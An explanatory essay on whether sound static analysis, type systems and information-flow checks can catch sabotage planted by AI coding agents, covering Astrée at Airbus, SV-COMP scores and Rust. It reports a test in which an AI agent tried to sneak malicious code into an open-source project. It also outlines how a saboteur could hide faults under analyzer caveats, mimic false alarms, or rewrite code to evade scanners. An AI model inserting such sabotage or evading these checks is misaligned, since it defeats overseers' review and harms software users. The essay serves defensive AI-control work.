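# Can sound static analysis catch deliberate sabotage in code written by AI agents?

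## What sound analysis promises, and what sabotage is

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to produce faster code, and programmers now also use it to find faults or to prove that a given kind of fault is absent. An analysis is sound if it reports every violation of the property it checks, provided its stated assumptions hold. Neither testing nor human review offers a guarantee that strong, so sound analysis appeals to anyone who has to accept code from an author they do not fully trust. Sabotage in software is a fault that the code's author put there on purpose, and a backdoor is sabotage that gives someone hidden access or control. Security researchers have worried about planted faults since at least the early 1970s. The worry has become more practical now that much new code comes from coding agents, which are AI systems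 that write and change software with little supervision.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's shared codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By October the share was 90%, according to LeMagIT's article on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). At OpenAI, 98% of employees use the company's coding agent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026). People still review code at both companies, but Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change at Anthropic. When the company looked back at the bugs that had caused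 earlier incidents on claude.ai, it estimated that this reviewer would have spotted about one in three, and those were presumably honest mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off Anthropic's misuse filters. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent believed the exercise was fictional.

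### Properties, alarms and scanners

A property is a precise statement about a program's behavior, such as "no read outside an array". Some properties make sense for almost any program. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) lists the usual ones, such as no division by zero and no use of memory that the program has already released. Other properties are specific to a program or library, such as always opening a file before reading from it. Others limit where information may travel, such as "no secret reaches public output". A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output hold the same entries as the input, in ascending order.

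Suppose a program keeps ten prices in an array, at positions 0 to 9, and prints the price at position *i*. If *i* comes straight from the user's keyboard, an analyzer can determine from the program's text alone that nothing keeps *i* below 10. It then raises an alarm, which is a report that it could not rule out a violation. Now suppose the program instead computes *i* by squaring a whole number, taking the remainder after division by 4, and adding 8. The remainder for a square is always 0 or 1, so *i* is always 8 or 9 and every read is safe. But an analyzer that uses only the general rule that a remainder after division by 4 lies between 0 and 3 will place *i* between 8 and 11 and raise an alarm. This is a false alarm, meaning an alarm for a violation that cannot occur in any run.

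The analyzer in this example is still sound, because it has missed nothing. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that the word "sound" causes some confusion. People who build automated testing tools call a tool sound if every error it reports is real, no matter how many it misses. That guarantee is of little use against sabotage, because the worry is a fault that goes unreported.

Many tools called static analyzers are scanners, which look for known kinds of fault and may miss some. For example, a scanner that searches for calls to a risky library function can miss the same mistake in a hand-written loop. Scanner builders usually accept such misses deliberately. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) explains that developers take a bug finder seriously only if it raises few false alarms, and cutting false alarms usually means missing more real errors. Facebook has built scanners on the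 same reasoning. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) describes one that looks for data races, where two threads of a program use the same memory without coordination, and calls it unsound by design. In lecture slides, Patrick Cousot (2014), one of the founders of the theory behind sound analysis, listed the commercial scanners Coverity and Klocwork among the methods with "no correctness guarantee at all".

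Sound analyzers exist for widely used languages, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has examined several. Under its *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a tool had to produce findings for at least 60% of either the faulty or the fault-free places for at least one kind of fault, and a single incorrect finding disqualified it. In the next round, Black and Walia (2020) concluded in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* that two analyzers for the C language, Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, had met the standard. Through the two tools' output, the examiners also found thousands of mistakes in their own list of known errors in the test programs.

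### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can reduce false alarms but cannot eliminate them. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the word "while" appears in it, which a tool can easily answer.

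Møller and Schwartzbach show why with a simple case. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a variable keeps the same value in every run. We could then run it on a program that sets *x* to 17, runs some other program *P*, and sets *x* to 18 once *P* finishes. The variable *x* stays at 17 exactly when *P* never finishes. The tool could therefore tell, for any *P*, whether *P* ever finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no program can do. The textbook also proves that even among programs that finish on every input, no analyzer can decide in every case whether a program may fail.

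Even a small program can be hard to analyze. One of the textbook's examples reads three integers and checks whether their cubes add up to 42. From 1954 until 2019, nobody knew whether any input would pass that check. Then a search that took over a million hours of computing found one.

So a fully automatic tool that always finishes and accepts every program in an ordinary language must sometimes miss violations, raise false alarms, or answer "maybe". Its designer can choose among these failures. A scanner's failures are partly missed violations, while a sound analyzer's are false alarms or "maybe" answers. A tool that answered "maybe" to every question would be sound, so a sound analyzer's usefulness depends on how often it can rule violations out. Cousot notes in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that for any automatic sound method there are infinitely many programs on which it reports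 errors that cannot happen. A finer analysis can often remove the false alarms for a particular program, but it requires more computation.

People can also help a tool with the proof, or restrict the language they write the program in. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, whose rules on recursion guarantee that every program terminates. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a tool from deciding whether a Rocq program terminates, because the answer is always yes.

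### Why a planted violation gets no special protection

The argument for using sound analysis against sabotage is that it covers every possible run of a program, across all inputs and environments, and any violation must occur in one of those runs. Cousot pictures the possible runs as curves on a chart and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing follows only a few of the curves. A sound analysis computes a region that contains all of them; abstract interpretation, for example, does this using approximations. If the region doesn't overlap the forbidden zone, no run can reach an erroneous state.

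This argument doesn't depend on why the author wrote the code. If a planted fault violates the checked property, some curve enters the forbidden zone. The region contains that curve, so it also overlaps the zone, and the analyzer raises an alarm, just as it would for an accidental fault.

This matters most for faults that rarely appear. Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence applies to honest mistakes, and even more to sabotage, because a saboteur has some control over how often the fault appears. If a fault appears for just one value of a 64-bit input, a billion random tests a second for a year have about one chance in 600 of hitting it. A sound analyzer covers that run along with every other. Møller and Schwartzbach print a short C program with several memory errors that occur only when the program starts with one particular number of arguments.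 A standard compiler with its usual warnings switched on detects none of them, and ordinary tests would very likely miss them too. An analysis that tracked, even approximately, which pointers might be null or no longer valid could catch many of them.

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) reasoned that more code review and testing may work reasonably well if most security flaws are accidents, but are much less likely to help if the significant ones are malicious. They suggested that measures such as hiring more trustworthy programmers might then be more productive. For the properties it covers, sound analysis gives the same guarantee whether the code's author makes a mistake or inserts a flaw deliberately, which is unusual among defenses against faults.

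All this depends on two conditions, and both matter more when the code's author is an adversary. The first is that somebody has to act on the alarm. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) observes that a sound analysis may produce so many false alarms that the developer overlooks the real flaw among them. A team can prevent this by accepting code only when the analyzer raises no alarms, since the absence of alarms amounts to a proof that the property holds. But harmless code must then be rewritten until the analyzer can follow it, which human programmers have tended to find too much work. It is probably less of a burden for a coding agent, which can redo a function in minutes.

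The other condition is that the assumptions hold. Analyzers for real languages often don't fully account for features that are hard to model, and *Software is infrastructure* quotes a description of them as sound "except for the usual caveats that experts know about". An honest mistake falls under one of these caveats largely by chance, but a saboteur may know the caveats and choose a fault that falls under one.

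### Intent is not a property of the text

Two programmers could write identical files, one forgetting to check an array index and the other leaving out the check to exploit the gap later. An analyzer computes its result from the text, so it must return the same result for both files. It can report that a read may fall outside the array, but not whether the programmer intended it.

Landwehr and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they sorted 50 documented security flaws by origin. They used "malicious flaw" as shorthand for a flaw that a person had introduced with malicious intent, because they did not wish "to endow programs with intentions". They classified 32 of the flaws as inadvertent and 10 as malicious, 7 of which were viruses or similar self-copying programs. The other 8 came from features that someone had added deliberately but without malice. A remote debugging facility,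 for instance, can also serve as a way into the system. Landwehr and colleagues warned that the sample was not representative, so the proportions mean little. They conceded that an author could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident, but expected to be able to tell the two apart in practice because nobody writes a Trojan horse by mistake. A Trojan horse is a program that poses as a useful service while abusing its user's access rights. Their reasoning is fair for a virus but much less convincing for a single missing check, where the code can be identical whether the omission was accidental or deliberate.

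A defender can reject code that violates a property without establishing what the agent intended, or whether "intended" is even the right word. Sabotage that violates no stated property is harder to catch. Landwehr and colleagues define a security flaw as any part of a program that could lead to a breach of the system's security requirements, so finding flaws takes some knowledge of those requirements. An analyzer needs them stated formally.

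A login routine might accept each user's password and also one fixed password that its author chose. If it never crashes, divides by zero or reads outside an array, an analyzer that checks only for those errors can correctly report no violation. The routine has a logic fault, meaning that it runs without crashing but does the wrong thing, and this particular fault is also a backdoor. If the specification requires the routine to grant access only when the password matches the one on record for that user, the code violates it, and a sound check of that requirement cannot pass the code. But someone has to write that requirement first, and a weak specification can let the backdoor through as easily as having none.

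## How a sound analyzer covers every run of a program

Even a modest program has too many possible runs to list. Abstract interpretation, the method behind the best-known sound analyzers, instead uses descriptions that each stand for many program states and carries them through the whole program.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the theory's origin to a 1973 summer school where Radhia Cousot saw Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct. Dijkstra had to invent the facts that made each proof work, whereas an abstract interpreter computes such facts from the program's text.

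### States, intervals and the soundness condition

At any moment, a program's state consists of its current location in the code and the contents of its memory. At a given location, such as a line that writes to an array, the memory can have many different contents across all possible runs. *R*, for "reachable", is the set of all those contents. The write is safe if nothing in *R* would send it outside the array. Because of Rice's theorem, no tool can compute *R* exactly for every program, so an abstract interpreter computes a description, *A*, of a set that contains all of *R*.

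For whole numbers, the simplest useful description is an interval. The interval [0, 9] stands for the ten numbers from 0 to 9, and a description of the whole memory has one interval for each variable. The Greek letter γ (gamma) marks the step from a description to everything it stands for, so γ([0, 9]) is the set {0, 1, …, 9}. The analysis is sound at this location if

*R* ⊆ γ(*A*)

This means that the description stands for every state that some run can reach here, though it may also include states that no run reaches. If γ(*A*) contains no error state, then neither does *R*, and the analyzer has proved the location safe.

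To find *A* for each location, the analyzer replaces every statement with an operation on intervals. If *i* is in [0, 9], then after `i = i + 1` it is in [1, 10]. Each of these operations must meet a soundness condition of its own. If *F* is what the statement does to real states and *F*♯ is its counterpart for descriptions, then

*F*(γ(*A*)) ⊆ γ(*F*♯(*A*))

If we run the statement on any state that the old description covers, the new description covers the outcome. The analyzer's designers have to establish this once for each kind of statement. It then holds for every program built from those statements, including programs written by someone trying to get a fault past the analyzer.

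A test such as `if (i < 5)` splits [0, 9] into [0, 4] for one branch and [5, 9] for the other. Where the branches meet again, the analyzer joins their intervals into the smallest interval that contains both. If one branch sets *k* to 1 and the other sets it to 7, the join is [1, 7], which includes five values that *k* never has. Joining loses detail but keeps the analysis practical. Keeping the branches separate would double the number of cases at every test, so thirty tests in a row would produce more than a billion cases.

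### A loop over an array

Loops need one more idea, because a loop can go round any number of times. Suppose the array *t* has 100 cells, with numbers 0 to 99, and a program fills it with zeros:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 100) {
    t[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

When execution first reaches the loop test, *i* is in [0, 0]. After one pass through the body it may also be 1, so the join is [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. The analyzer could continue for a hundred rounds, but a loop with a limit of a billion would take far too long, and for a loop with no limit the range would never stop growing. So if a bound keeps moving, the analyzer sets it to infinity, a step called widening.

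| Round | *i* at the loop test | *i* in the body | *i* after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |
| After one tightening step | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |

The loop test recovers most of the precision that widening loses. Only values below 100 enter the loop body, so the range there is [0, 99], and adding 1 gives [1, 100]. Joining that with the starting value gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞), so the analyzer can stop growing the range. One more round, a step called narrowing, tightens the range at the loop test from [0, ∞) to [0, 100].

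This range is a fixed point, meaning that another trip round the loop gives the same range back. With ⊔ for the join, [0, 100] solves the equation

*X* = [0, 0] ⊔ ((*X* ∩ (−∞, 99]) + 1)

The fixed point extends the result to runs of every length. The starting value of *i* lies in *X*, and one pass through the loop takes any value in *X* to a value in *X*, so *i* remains in *X* after any number of passes. In the loop body, *i* stays in [0, 99] and all of those cells exist, so the analyzer has proved the write safe.

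If the test is `i <= 100` instead, the range of `i` in the loop body becomes [0, 100]. The array has no cell 100, so the analyzer raises an alarm. This alarm is true, because the last pass writes past the end of the array. Such off-by-one errors are common in C, so a reviewer who spotted this one would probably put it down to carelessness, but the analyzer raises the same alarm whoever wrote the line.

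### False alarms and relations between variables

Intervals describe each variable separately, which causes many false alarms. Suppose *x* is in [0, 10] and the program sets `y = x`. Then *y* also gets the interval [0, 10], but the intervals don't record that the two are equal. They allow *x* to be 0 while *y* is 10, or the reverse, so the analyzer computes [−10, 10] for *x* − *y*, which is 0 in every real run.

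If the program now divides by *x* − *y* + 1, the analyzer computes a range of [−9, 11] for the divisor. That range contains 0, so the analyzer raises an alarm for division by zero. The alarm is false because the divisor is always 1.

A richer abstract domain removes the false alarm. A domain is a family of descriptions and the operations on them. The octagon domain, which Antoine Miné developed, keeps bounds on each variable and on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. After `y = x`, the analyzer records that *x* − *y* ≤ 0 and *y* − *x* ≤ 0. Therefore *x* − *y* must be 0, so the analyzer finds that the divisor is exactly 1 and raises no alarm.

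The extra precision takes a lot of computation. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs of them, so tools usually apply octagons only to small groups of variables. Designers have also had little more than experience to guide their choice of domain. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much a domain overestimates a program's real behavior, and uses it to compare four domains.

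The same kind of false alarm turned up in real aircraft software. Airbus uses Astrée, an analyzer that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001. *Astrée*, a paper by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, describes a program that looks up entries in a table of 8,192, of which only those up to about number 1,118 hold real data. The program adds a starting position between 0 and 1,117 to an offset between 0 and 341. Intervals allow any sum from 0 to 1,458, so Astrée raised an alarm about entries past the real data. In fact, a high starting position always came with a small offset, and no run went past 1,118.

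Octagons can express that relation, but Astrée had merged the possible cases too early and kept only a loose version of it. The engineers added a hint to analyze the cases separately, but the alarm remained until Astrée's developers also improved how it combines results from intervals and octagons.

### Astrée's record at Airbus

False alarms were the main obstacle to proving large programs safe. General-purpose analyzers typically raised them on 10% to 20% of a program's basic C operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

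Astrée's developers reduced the number of false alarms by specializing in control software that repeats one cycle of reading inputs, computing and writing outputs. They built domains for the calculations such software performs. For example, a program may store in a variable *B* whether *X* is zero, and much later divide by *X* only if *B* is false. One domain keeps track of the link between *B* and *X*, so Astrée raises no alarm about the division. Another domain handles digital filters, which smooth sensor readings. Souyris and Delmas recall in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that before this domain existed, Astrée raised many false alarms about numbers growing too large.

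In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as division by zero or writes outside an array. It analyzed the program's 132,000 lines of C in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, using 300 MB of memory and raising no false alarms. Airbus was using the tool on the A380's flight control software by the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew. According to lecture slides by Cousot (2007), the programs grew from 130,000 lines for the first version of the A340's main flight control computer to 1,000,000 for the A380's.

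Delmas and Souyris describe another control program in more detail. It had about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about 6 hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many of them came from a block of code that the program used repeatedly. Astrée widened too often there, so the ranges it computed for the block's variables became far too large. Airbus couldn't change how often Astrée widened, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen half as often, which eliminated 140 alarms.

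Many of the remaining 327 alarms involved a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighboring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighboring entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée analyzed all positions in the table together and could not rule out a difference of 0. The engineers inserted a hint that made Astrée analyze each position separately, which removed another 316 alarms, including many in other parts of the program that used the function's results.

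One of the 11 remaining alarms was real. The code divided by the sum of two input values after checking that both were at least 25. Both values came from outside the program and could change between the check and the division, so the check did not rule out division by zero. A person reading the code could easily think it did. Another true alarm concerned a constant too large for its variable, which most compilers would have handled as the programmer intended. Delmas and Souyris report that someone from industry with no special expertise in the tool eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

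Astrée did this on a kind of program unusually well suited to analysis. Airbus had generated most of the code automatically from diagrams, and the version of Astrée that the École Normale Supérieure described did not cover programs that use recursion or request memory while they run. Most code that agents write does at least one of these. A successor project, AstréeA, targeted 1.6 million lines of Airbus software in which several tasks run at once. After four years its prototype could analyze the whole program, "albeit with many alarms", according to the French research agency ANR. AbsInt, the company that now sells Astrée, says the tool has since analyzed projects with more than 10 million lines and also covers C++ and data races. But being able to analyze a large program does not bring a team close to a proof if the analysis raises thousands of alarms.

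### Recent results without hand tuning

Airbus engineers and Astrée's developers adjusted the tool to one program at a time. A company that wants to check everything its coding agents write needs to know how well analyzers perform on unfamiliar code without adjustment. The best public evidence is an annual competition for automatic verifiers. The latest round tested 61 tools for C on 36,402 tasks, as Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. Each task pairs a program with a property, and a tool has 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the property holds.

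A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported violation earns 1. A false alarm costs 16 points and a wrong proof costs 32, so one wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. Two of the entrants, Goblint and Mopsa, are abstract interpreters:

| Category | Highest possible score | Goblint | Mopsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integer overflow | 13,281 | 8,658 | 9,906 |
| Memory safety | 6,529 | 2,840 | 3,165 |
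| A given function never runs | 23,331 | 4,664 | 4,501 |
| Larger software systems | 7,140 | 457 | 2,746 |
| Proofs only, all categories | 48,413 | 22,673 | 20,637 |

Both tools got a little under half of the points available for proofs. They did best on integer overflow, where the property is the same for every program. They did much worse on proving that a given function never runs, a property the organizers use to encode program-specific conditions. Such conditions are closer to what a reviewer would want to check when looking for a backdoor. The first four rows slightly understate the tools' performance on proofs, because the maximum scores in those rows also include points for finding violations.

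Goblint got all its points from proofs. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026), a paper on detecting data races, explains why this is normal for an abstract interpreter. An error that appears in the interpreter's description of a program may not occur in any real run, so the tool usually returns "unknown" for a faulty program. A team deciding whether to accept an agent's code can reasonably treat "unknown" as a refusal, as long as the tool doesn't also return it for too much good code.

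NIST tested for the opposite risk, that an analyzer misses errors, and found that Astrée and Frama-C met its criteria for sound analyzers. Black and Walia considered 19,142 faulty places in the test programs, across 15 classes of weakness. AbsInt says that Astrée reported all 18,954 faulty places in the sets of test cases it ran on, and that at least two other tools were considered but did not pass. The result is impressive, but the material was easy. The test programs are artificial and about 200 lines each, and the tools' makers helped NIST run them. Black and Walia also found that precise analysis takes careful setup, because the tool needs a detailed description of the compiler and the machine.

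### Why every alarm needs an answer

If a sound analyzer raises no alarms, it has proved that the program has the property being checked. If a reviewer dismisses even one alarm, the property holds only if the reviewer was right. Delmas and Souyris explain that Airbus uses Astrée to prove that no errors can occur, not to search for them, so its engineers have to investigate every alarm.

A less obvious reason they give is that one alarm can hide others. A C program may do anything after a write outside an array, so Astrée stops following the runs in which that happens and continues with only the rest. In their example, an array has 4 cells and *i* is between 0 and 10. The program sets *x* to 1, writes to cell *i*, and divides by *x*. Astrée raises an alarm for the write but not for the division, even though a write outside the array could overwrite *x* with 0 and make the division fail too.

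In the loop with `i <= 100`, the analysis continues after the alarm for the write with *i* in [0, 99]. Adding 1 gives at most 100, which still passes the loop test. By this calculation no run leaves the loop, so the analyzer treats the code after it as unreachable and raises no alarms there. The real program would probably write one cell past the end of the array and continue. Astrée can warn that a loop never ends, which would be a clue. But anyone who dismissed the first alarm as a harmless mistake would have left everything after the loop unchecked.

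Souyris and Delmas call judging alarms by hand "error-prone and time-consuming". The engineer has to work backward through the program from the alarm to its cause. Airbus's engineers usually copied the suspect code into a small test program, which is much quicker to analyze. If the alarm disappears there, that suggests but doesn't prove that it was false. A reviewer's past accuracy is also a poor guide to how well they would catch sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a fault whose alarm resembles the tool's usual false alarms.

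Removing false alarms by making the analysis more precise, as Airbus did, is safer than dismissing them by argument. A coding agent could do much of this work. Astrée accepts hints, such as an instruction to analyze each table position separately, and a useless hint doesn't make the analysis unsound. It also accepts assumptions about the program's environment, such as the range of an input, but doesn't check them, so a false one can remove a true alarm. An agent may therefore add hints freely, but someone else has to approve the assumptions. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) proposes computing the results for every possible set of optional assumptions, which could help a reviewer see which alarms disappear only because of a particular one.

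*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that uses a language model but does not let it decide whether to dismiss a warning. The model writes a harness, a small program that runs the suspect code in a suitable setting, and the sound analyzer Frama-C/Eva then examines it. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva establishes that the error cannot occur in the harness, and keeps the warning if the error remains possible. If Eva runs out of time, EVIDENT retries with settings that require less computation, and if it still gets no usable result, it marks the warning as unresolved.

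This division of labor is sensible because a model can't get a warning dismissed just by arguing well. But the proof covers only the harness. If the harness leaves out a situation that the real program can reach, Eva can correctly find no error in the harness while the program still has one. When sabotage is a concern, the model that writes the harness therefore needs to be independent of the agent that wrote the code, and someone still has to check that the harness is broad enough.

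### What scanners offer instead

CodeQL and Semgrep are two of the most widely used scanners. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, for instance to check whether text from a web form can reach a database command. Semgrep compares code with patterns that look much like code. Both are fast and handle many more languages and kinds of fault than sound analyzers do. But if a scanner reports nothing, that means only that none of its rules matched. The École Normale Supérieure calls this approach "static testing", as opposed to verification.

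Scanners give up the guarantee partly to avoid false alarms, but they still raise many. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) ran CodeQL and two other scanners, Infer and Cppcheck, on the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the media library Libav, looking for three serious kinds of memory error. Two people labeled each of 364 warnings, sampling where a tool had raised more than 100 in a project. Only 45, or 12%, were real bugs. The labeling took about 100 person-hours, or more than two hours per real bug. At that pace, 1,000 alarms from a sound analyzer would take about 275 person-hours. If every judgment was right, the team would then have a proof, which checking a scanner's warnings can't provide because the scanner may have missed an unknown number of bugs.

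In tests for NIST (2023), the rate at which tools found bugs differed between those the examiners had injected and those already in the programs. NIST took this as a sign that the injected bugs needed to be more realistic. It is also a reason not to assume that a scanner will catch sabotage as often as it catches ordinary mistakes.

The difference between a sound analyzer and a scanner matters more when the author can run the tool before submitting the code, as a coding agent usually can. If an agent revises its code until a sound analyzer reports nothing, the property holds in the final code, provided that the tool's assumptions also hold, including those about language features that practical analyzers skip. With a scanner, the agent may have removed the fault or only rewritten it in a form that no rule matches, and the report is clean either way. An agent can hide a fault like this without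 bad intent, simply by trying to make a warning go away.

Scanners are still worth running, even on languages that sound analyzers can handle. Black and Walia note that many classes of weakness have no formal description, so a sound analyzer has nothing to prove about them. A password written into the source code, for example, causes no run-time error for Astrée to report, but a scanner with a suitable rule may well find it.

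## Type systems and control of information flow

Astrée must infer most of the facts it needs about a program. With a type system, the programmer supplies many of these facts by declaring what kind of data each variable holds and what each function accepts and returns. The compiler checks every line against these declarations and rejects the program if any line fails. Most programmers already use some kind of type checker. With suitable types, a type checker can rule out faults as different as data races and leaked passwords.

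### What a type checker guarantees

A type checker applies small rules, roughly one for each construct in the language. Textbooks write the rule for addition like this:

```
e : int      e′ : int
---------------------
     e + e′ : int
```

If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. To check `x + 1`, the compiler looks up the type of `x`. If `x` is a whole number, so is the sum, but if `x` is text, no rule applies and the compiler rejects the expression. To check a function call, the compiler needs only the called function's declared type, not its body, so it can check a large program piece by piece.

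A type system is sound if every program that passes the checker has well-defined behavior when it runs. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual proof has two parts. Preservation means that a well-typed program is still well typed after each step it takes. Progress means that a well-typed program has either finished or has a well-defined next step. Together they show that a well-typed program's behavior stays well defined however long it runs. The language's designers prove both theorems once, for every program that passes the checker.

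Because of Rice's theorem, a sound type checker also rejects some harmless programs. A programmer can't ignore a type error as they could an alarm from Astrée, because the program won't compile until they change the line. But they can often use an escape hatch, a feature that switches off some of the checks. Most "safe" languages have one, and Timany and colleagues point out that the usual soundness theorem doesn't apply to programs that use it.

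### Memory safety in Rust

C has types too, but its compiler accepts a program that writes outside an array or uses memory it has already released. Rust prevents these errors while still giving programmers low-level control. It is only the second language the Linux kernel has adopted, according to *A Hybrid Approach to Semi-automated Rust Verification* (2024).

Many memory errors need two ingredients, as Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, explain: two routes to the same piece of memory, and a change made through one of them. Rust's type system allows either ingredient but not both at once. This short program breaks the rule:

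```
let mut prices = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &mut prices[0];
prices.push(40);
*first = 15;
```

The second line borrows the list, which gives `first` temporary exclusive access to it. The borrow lasts until the last use of `first`, on the fourth line. Adding a price with `push` on the third line also requires exclusive access, so the compiler rejects that line. If the compiler allowed this, the program might have to move the list to a larger block of memory to fit a fourth price and release the old one, and `first` would then point to released memory. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the first borrow ends before the second begins, and the compiler accepts the program.

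The same rules prevent data races. A thread that sends a list to another thread gives up ownership of it, and the compiler rejects any later line in which the sender uses the list. Several threads may read a list at the same time, but only while none of them can change it. Rust's checker is designed to exclude all data races, whereas Facebook's race detector misses some by design.

Rust enforces some of its memory safety with checks at run time. If a program tries to read the price at position 12 of a ten-item list, a check stops it before it reads anything. This protects the memory but may crash the program, so Airbus would want a proof that the bad index never occurs.

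Some code can't follow the ownership rules, such as calls to the operating system and certain data structures that need two pointers to the same mutable memory. Rust lets programmers write such code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler checks less. *Fearless Unsafe* (2024) notes that an unsafe operation outside such a block doesn't compile. Someone reviewing an agent's code can therefore find every `unsafe` block with a simple search, and a project can set the compiler to reject them. But Rust's standard libraries use unsafe code widely, so a program with no `unsafe` blocks of its own still relies on unsafe code written by others.

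### What RustBelt proved

Library authors argue that their unsafe code is harmless because they have wrapped it in functions that nobody can misuse. Jung and colleagues set out to turn that argument into a proof. They wrote down a simplified version of the language, λRust, and defined for each type what it means for a value to behave safely, regardless of how the code inside works. They then proved three things:

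- Every typing rule of λRust is correct under this definition.
- A program that is safe under this definition never has undefined behavior, which includes illegal memory accesses and data races.
- Several widely used libraries with unsafe code inside, including those for locks and for pointers that share ownership of a value, behave as their types promise.

They checked all of it in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. One of the libraries is `Cell`, which lets a program change a value through a shared reference and so seems to break Rust's central rule. It is safe because `Cell` returns only copies of its content, so no pointer into it can become invalid, and because the compiler doesn't let two threads share a `Cell`.

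The theorem covers libraries with unsafe code only if each is proved to meet a condition specific to that library. Jung and colleagues proved this for about ten libraries, which they first translated into λRust. They left out traits, which Rust programs use constantly, and the weaker memory ordering of real processors. Other researchers sometimes overstate the result. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026), for example, summarizes it as showing that well-typed safe Rust can't have undefined behavior, even when it uses libraries with unsafe code inside.

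People had already found several soundness bugs in Rust's type system and libraries when Jung and colleagues discovered another while building their model. One earlier bug arose from combining several libraries that each seemed safe alone. A capable saboteur might look for such gaps, which an honest programmer would rarely run into. *A Hybrid Approach to Semi-automated Rust Verification* argues that checking the growing volume of unsafe code will take more efficient tools, and combines one verifier for safe code with another for unsafe code.

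Safe Rust prevents a large class of memory errors in code from an untrusted agent with little extra effort, provided the libraries and the compiler are sound. It does not stop a program from emailing the customer database to a stranger, because that requires no memory error.

### Noninterference

A team that worries about leaks wants to know that no secret reaches a public output. Suppose a program *P* takes a secret input *s* and a public input *p*, and *P*pub(*s*, *p*) is the part of its output that outsiders can see. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *p*,

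*P*pub(*s*₁, *p*) = *P*pub(*s*₂, *p*)

In words, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs give the same public outputs, so an outsider who sees those outputs learns nothing about the secret, however clever they are.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, defining it for a computer with many users. A group *G* of users does not interfere with user *u* if deleting all of *G*'s commands from any history *w* of commands never changes the output *u* sees. Formally, ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*p*G(*w*)⟧ᵤ for every *w*, where ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ is what *u* sees after *w*, and *p*G(*w*) is *w* without *G*'s commands. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference has been quite successful as a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified data.

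Noninterference differs from the properties that Astrée checks because an analyzer has to reason about pairs of runs. A division by zero happens in one run, so it fits Cousot's picture of a single curve that enters a forbidden zone. But if a program prints 7, nobody can tell from that run alone whether 7 depends on the password, so a leak shows up only when we compare two runs. The argument about sabotage still applies. If planted code leaks a secret, some pair of runs that differ only in the secret has different public outputs, and a sound analysis can't accept the program.

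The formula also works for integrity if "secret" is replaced with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". It then requires that untrusted input never affect a trusted result, such as the account number on a payment.

### Two leaks and the rules that stop them

Dorothy Denning worked out in the 1970s how a compiler could check programs for such flows. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) recast her method as a type system and proved that it guarantees noninterference. In the simplest version, every variable has a level, either L (low, for public data) or H (high, for secrets). Information may move from L to H but not from H to L.

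The obvious leak is a direct flow:

```
leak := secret
```

Here `leak` has level L and `secret` has level H. The assignment rule requires both sides to have the same level. The checker may raise the level of the right-hand side but never lower it, so it accepts `secret := leak` and rejects `leak := secret`.

A flow through an `if` is harder to spot. Suppose `secret` is either 0 or 1:

```
if secret = 1 then leak := 1 else leak := 0
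```

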